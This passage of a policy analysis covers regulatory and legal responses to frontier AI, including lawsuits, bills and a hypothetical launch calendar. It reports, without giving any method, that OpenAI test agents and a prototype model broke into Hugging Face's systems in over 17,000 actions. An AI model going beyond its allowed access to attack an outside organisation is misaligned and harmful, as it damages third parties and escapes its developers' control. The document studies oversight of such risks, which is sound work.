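OpenAI would have had trouble accepting the last demand in full, because its own safety framework requires it to find out how well its models can hack, and California and the EU expect developers to test for such dangers. Without these tests, it could not have established that GPT-6 Astra met its Critical threshold. The pauses and extra monitoring OpenAI introduced that August addressed part of the concern, but it continued to test its models' hacking ability.

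The letter had no legal force of its own. The attorneys general said OpenAI "may have violated" state and federal law, including laws on consumer protection and data privacy, but did not name a statute. Consumer protection law is hard to apply to the attack, for the same reason that it is hard for the FTC to apply. Data privacy law would be easier to apply if the agents had obtained people's personal information.

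A group of state attorneys general did sue OpenAI on 14 October, but over a different problem. According to Curi, they accuse the company of misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. This is a more conventional consumer case because the states can compare OpenAI's claims with what its customers experienced.

### California goes to court

California went further and sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit in November, less than seven weeks after sending the company a subpoena. His office could already meet regularly with OpenAI's senior staff under their 2025 agreement, but the subpoena let it demand evidence.

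Because Bonta chose the older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, the state does not have to prove that the attack was a critical safety incident under SB 53. California's unfair-competition law covers any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice, and a prosecutor can use a violation of another law as proof of an unlawful practice.

The penalty is up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. In their August letter, the 15 attorneys general cited Hugging Face's finding that the agents took more than 17,000 actions during the attack. One defendant could owe about $42.5 million if a court treated each action as a violation, but at most $2,500 if it treated the whole attack as one.

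The nuisance claim could matter more than the penalties because, if the state wins, a judge could impose rules on how OpenAI tests its models. A public nuisance is something that harms a community or a considerable number of people, and a court can order whoever caused it to remove the danger. California local governments used this law against former makers of lead paint, who agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million. OpenAI can argue that an attack on one company did not harm the public in this sense. The state can reply that many people depend on Hugging Face and that unsafe testing puts others at risk.

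### What the investigations have produced

Italy's emergency order is the only one of these actions that clearly changed ChatGPT. OpenAI had a strong reason to comply quickly, because ChatGPT stayed offline in Italy until the company did. In the other investigations, OpenAI has been free to sell ChatGPT while it answers questions.

| Investigation | What officials sought | Outcome by early December 2026 |
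|---|---|---|
| Italy's emergency order, March 2023 | Better privacy information, rights to object and age checks | **Product changed** within four weeks |
| FTC demand, July 2023 | 49 answers and 17 categories of documents | No public result |
| Italy's decision, November 2024 | €15 million fine and a media campaign | **Court reversal** in March 2026 |
| Letter from 15 attorneys general, August 2026 | Preserved documents, protection for employees and a halt to some hacking tests | Still open; OpenAI continued to assess hacking abilities |
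| EU requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, October 2026 | Details of the breaches and the companies' safeguards | Still open; formal proceedings possible in December or January |
| FTC demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, October 2026 | Documents on incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy | Still open |
| Consumer lawsuit by a group of states, October 2026 | Action over allegedly misleading safety claims | Still open |
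| California lawsuit, November 2026 | Penalties and court orders on OpenAI's conduct | Still open |

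## What these demands change in a consumer release

A developer has to fit all these demands into one launch plan. Suppose a company called Tarn, whose chatbot has 900 million weekly users, wants to release a new frontier model in the United States and the EU on 2 March 2027. Tarn earns more than $500 million a year, has signed the EU's Code of Practice and keeps its model weights private. The model is good enough at hacking that US officials will probably treat it as a covered frontier model.

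### From 60 days before launch to 30 days after

| Day | Date | Step | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before −60 | 2026 | Tell the European Commission that training will pass 10^25 operations, within two weeks of knowing it | Law |
| −60 | 1 January | Finish a nearly final version and start testing what it can do | Tarn chooses the date; state law makes it follow its own published testing rules |
| −60 | 1 January | Ask US officials whether the model is covered | Request |
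| −50 to −15 | 11 January to 15 February | Let outside testers attack the model and its safeguards | Law in the EU, through the Code; Tarn chooses how long |
| −45 to −15 | 16 January to 15 February | Give the US government access for the full 30 days | Request |
| −15 | 15 February | Decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Company choice, within its published framework |
| −14 | 16 February | Open a preview to about 20 approved partners | Request |
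| −14 | 16 February | Publish a report on the model's tests and risks | Law in California and New York |
| 0 | 2 March | Send the AI Office a safety report and publish a summary of the training content | Law in the EU |
| 0 | 2 March | Release the model to everyone, with age prediction, and keep the most advanced hacking abilities for verified users | Company choice |
| 0 to +30 | 2 March to 1 April | Report any serious incident, within 24 hours to 15 days depending on the rule | Law |
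| +21 | 23 March | Send the full EU safety report, if Tarn filed only an interim one at launch | Law in the EU |
| +30 | 1 April | Review complaints and misuse, and decide whether more users can have the restricted abilities | Company choice |

The assumed lengths of the outside testing and the preview are based on GPT-5.6, whose outside red-teamers worked for about five weeks and whose preview lasted 13 days. Steps under the EU Code count as law here because Tarn uses the Code to show that it complies with the AI Act.

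Most of the legal steps on the calendar involve preparing documents. The state report is due when the preview starts, and the European documents are probably due the same day if one of the preview partners is in the EU. Like ChatGPT, Tarn's chatbot falls under the Digital Services Act, which requires a risk assessment before Tarn adds any feature likely to have a critical effect on the risks the act covers.

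The launch falls in the six-month gap between California's old and new chatbot rules for children, so Tarn decides most of its protections for teenagers itself. From July, it would have to complete a risk assessment before launching.

Tarn might also have joined the White House accord. Its members agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026 and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the arrangement self-regulatory.

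### The preview sets the date

Outside testing and government access both end on 15 February, so Tarn could release the model to everyone the next day. It waits another two weeks only because officials have asked for a preview. The executive order does not prevent them from asking for two more weeks, which would move the launch to 16 March. Tarn can refuse, but it would risk export controls like those on Anthropic.

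The 30 days of government access add no time to Tarn's schedule because the outside testers need the model for longer than that anyway. The same requirement would add about two weeks for a company that planned only two weeks of outside testing.

Legal deadlines rarely decide the release date, because staff can write the documents while the testers work. The law matters more when a test goes badly. Suppose the outside testers find a serious jailbreak on 10 February, and Tarn's framework bars a release until the company fixes it. If the repair and new tests take three weeks, the preview can't start until 3 March and the public has to wait until the 17th. Tarn's own rule causes the delay, but California and New York could penalise the company for ignoring it.

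### What real companies have changed

| Change | Who caused it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI delayed the public launch of GPT-5.6 by 13 days | US government request | Strong; OpenAI said so at the time |
| Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 18 days | US government order | Strong |
| Anthropic kept Mythos from general use in April 2026 | Anthropic | Strong; it acted before the executive order and gave its reasons |
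| OpenAI asked security researchers to verify their identity before using its most sensitive cyber abilities | OpenAI, under its own framework | Strong for the change, weaker for the motive |
| OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages | OpenAI, possibly with the government | Weak on the government's part |
| Google brought Bard to the EU months late in 2023 | Google, after an Irish regulator's questions | Fairly strong |
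| Meta brought its AI assistant to the EU late and with fewer features | Meta, after an Irish regulator's request about training data | Mixed |
| OpenAI brought its video generator Sora to the EU 81 days late | OpenAI | Weak as evidence that a particular rule was responsible |

Only the first two cases clearly show the US government changing when people could use a model. Astra is harder to classify because OpenAI had already delayed its rollout over cybersecurity concerns, according to Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026), and might have released the model in stages without any request.

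**Verified access** started well before the June order. In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring some businesses to provide a government ID before using its most advanced models through its developer interface. It opened a similar scheme for cybersecurity work in February 2026. OpenAI presented these checks as protection against misuse, though they also make it harder for a competitor to collect a model's answers and train on them. SB 53 now gives a company a legal reason to keep such checks if it has promised them in its framework.

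Some chatbots have launched later in Europe, for reasons that are less clear than companies sometimes suggest. Google opened Bard in the United States in March 2023 and in the EU that July, after Ireland's Data Protection Commission said it hadn't received enough information about privacy. In 2024 the same regulator asked Meta to delay training on Europeans' public posts, but did not ask it to withhold its assistant. Meta said the assistant would be second-rate without the data, and launched a text-only version in March 2025. All three delays began before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied, so they reflect privacy law and corporate caution more than that act.

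**Models kept for internal use** leave the least public evidence. In July 2025 OpenAI said it would be many months before it released a model as capable as the one that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It described that model as experimental, which is an ordinary reason not to release it. A company could also keep a model internal to avoid the duties that come with a release, but nobody has shown that one has. The public would then lose the model's benefits without necessarily escaping its risks. For example, OpenAI never meant to release the prototype that did most of the hacking of Hugging Face.

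### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

| Proposal | Who tests the model | What changes for Tarn |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised in November | Independent organisations | Outside evaluation becomes a federal duty. Tarn still chooses its launch date unless the government blocks the model. |
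| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Tarn needs government approval, which replaces the preview as the step that sets the date. |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Tests come before Tarn's own staff use the model, so the first checkpoint moves to some time before Tarn puts the model to work. |

Under MONITOR, Tarn would need the government's approval on 16 February, instead of facing a request it could in theory turn down. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect make the Trump administration's current approach official. The law could also be better for Tarn than the current approach if it gave the company written criteria and a decision it could challenge.

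The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious of the three. It would let the government limit how quickly a company's models become more capable and require a certain amount of human oversight. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people or organisations, which would have covered Hugging Face. But most of the measures would start only 18 months after the president signed the bill. If that happened on the day of Tarn's launch, they would apply from September 2028, when Tarn would probably have replaced the model several times. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders would begin almost immediately.

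The FRONTIER Act has changed a lot since July. The original covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and sorted developers into tiers by their AI spending over 36 months, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026). It would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the new version sets a minimum that states can exceed and adds AI self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. Rep. Jay Obernolte, the bill's best-known Republican supporter, introduced the July version with Trahan (Rep. Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026) but has not formally joined the revision so far.

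None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. That is a big change from the Great American AI Act, the draft that the FRONTIER Act came from. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told ArcaMax that the draft did too little to justify stopping states from passing their own safeguards.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control Congress from January, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Overriding a presidential veto would take about 290 and 67 votes, so any of these bills needs either Trump's signature or many Republican votes. Lau and colleagues expect states may move faster. California has already proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies.

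### Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow a different part of the process. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation based on risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace of development. One limit is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build the next one.

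The wait would not delay Tarn's launch. If it began on 1 January, when the model was nearly finished, it would end between 2 March and 1 April. The public could therefore be using the model while Tarn's researchers were still barred from using it to develop its successor. Consumers would notice the effect later, when the next model took longer to arrive.

Amodei opposes a complete pause because he thinks it is infeasible and would let authoritarian states get ahead. He argues for a delay so that companies have more time to check a model before it influences the next one. AI already does part of the research at these companies, so an unnoticed fault in one model could affect the next model's training.

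A wait like this would be hard to enforce. Tarn's engineers might use the new model to fix a bug in a payment page one day and a bug in the training software the next. An inspector would have to know which jobs counted as building the next model. Amodei's evaluators inside the company could help with that, but a law would still need to define which jobs count.

Anthropic has chosen to start with a 14-day wait that applies only to itself and that it may lengthen, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's wider proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside the company.

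### How far OpenAI changed its position

OpenAI partly returned to an old position when it called for binding rules in September 2026. It had supported licensing powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In 2025 it lobbied against SB 53 and warned Governor Newsom about the burden on small companies: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

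On 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed his executive order, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a plan for federal law. Under the plan, CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before public release, once it had enough staff and expertise. It could recommend changes but not block a model. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty. Federal law would also replace state laws on the same risks.

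Under the June plan, Tarn would have the clear advantage of knowing the latest date the review could end, which it doesn't know under the present system. But a government short of testers would lose its chance to finish the review. In comments on the plan, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) wrote that such a requirement binds companies only as far as CAISI's capacity allows. It suggested that, with only about five frontier developers to check, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors.

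After the attack on Hugging Face and the release of Astra, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for compulsory national rules based on what models can do. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), dated 9 September, he asked Congress to pass them before it adjourned. He also endorsed four California bills and said OpenAI had reconsidered some of them because of the recent jump in capabilities.

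OpenAI's position changed most clearly on incident reporting. In June it proposed reporting incidents involving "deployed models", which would have excluded most of what happened at Hugging Face. By September it wanted developers to promptly warn an affected organisation if a model broke through the organisation's security during development or testing and reached protected systems or data. It also wanted shared standards for when development should slow or stop.

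Euronews called this a U-turn, which is fair compared with OpenAI's position in 2025 but less so compared with June, when OpenAI already supported compulsory evaluation. Lehane's statement relied on the June plan for its federal framework and did not say that the government should be able to block a release. All three bills in Congress would give the government that power, and none would override stronger state laws. OpenAI promised in September to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", and publicly endorsing one of these bills would be much better evidence of a change than the statement.

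### Do the rules protect the largest companies?

People often suspect that OpenAI wants rules its smaller rivals cannot afford. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) observed that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. In an interview for *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, described the possible effect as a regulatory "moat", pointing to the cost of extra staff, technology, policies and committees. He also thought the protections might be necessary, and saw no contradiction in holding both views.

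The size of the advantage depends on the type of cost. Suppose lawyers, auditors and committees cost every covered developer $20 million a year. That is 4% of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but 0.1% for one earning $20 billion. The cost of monitoring, however, grows with the amount of work a company's models do, so a smaller developer with fewer agents would need less of it.

Lawmakers can exempt small companies from most duties, as SB 53 does, and Lehane says the rules should apply only to a handful of well-resourced laboratories. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says the Great American AI Act would have gone further than SB 53 by excluding developers earning $50 million or less from its definition of a frontier developer. These thresholds address the complaint about startups fairly well. They help a medium-sized challenger less, because it takes on the full set of duties just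 as it becomes a serious competitor.

A compulsory review before release could hurt the leading company most. If Tarn has the best model and must wait two weeks, its rivals get two more weeks to catch up, and a rival whose model is below the threshold doesn't have to wait. The moat argument is therefore much stronger against paperwork with a fixed cost, or rules that only the largest companies have seen, than against delays.

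Voluntary promises have also been least effective at securing delays, since competition led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause. Senator Adam Schiff, who introduced the MONITOR Act, similarly argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that only legislation can require every company to have independent monitors.

Amodei offers some evidence on the other side, as he believes competition can spread good practice in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. Anthropic's embedded evaluators fit this account to some extent. After Anthropic committed to using them, the White House accord recommended similar steps, and OpenAI began its own scheme in November. But letting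 in a few evaluators is easy compared with holding back a finished product, and Amodei himself now wants a law for that harder step.

### What a delay costs users and defenders

For most of Tarn's 900 million users, a two-week delay means using their current model for longer. That is a small loss for someone who wants help with an email, but the old model is not always safer. According to OpenAI's forecast, a billion turns on GPT-5.5 instead of GPT-5.6 Sol would include about 100,000 more prohibited answers about mental health, but about 200,000 fewer with prohibited sexual content.

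Safety work also has drawbacks for the developer. OpenAI said its stricter security had come at "great cost and delays to frontier research", Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. Some of that research could have produced better safeguards.

The harm to defenders may matter more. Lehane cites OpenAI president Greg Brockman's idea of a "defenders window", a limited period in which people protecting important systems can use the best models before similar hacking abilities become widespread. In Tarn's calendar, the US government gets the model on 16 January and the approved partners on 16 February. A hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used software gets it on 2 March, unless officials put them on the list. The preview helps those on the list but delays access for the others by two weeks.

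A licensing law could make this worse if nobody outside the government could use a model while the application was pending. Attackers would still have every other model on the market, and open models keep improving. OpenAI's June plan would partly address this by letting developers share a model with outside researchers and testing partners while the government reviews it. Under that plan, Tarn could have brought in some of its defenders in mid-January, a month earlier, though each additional partner would be another place the model could leak from.
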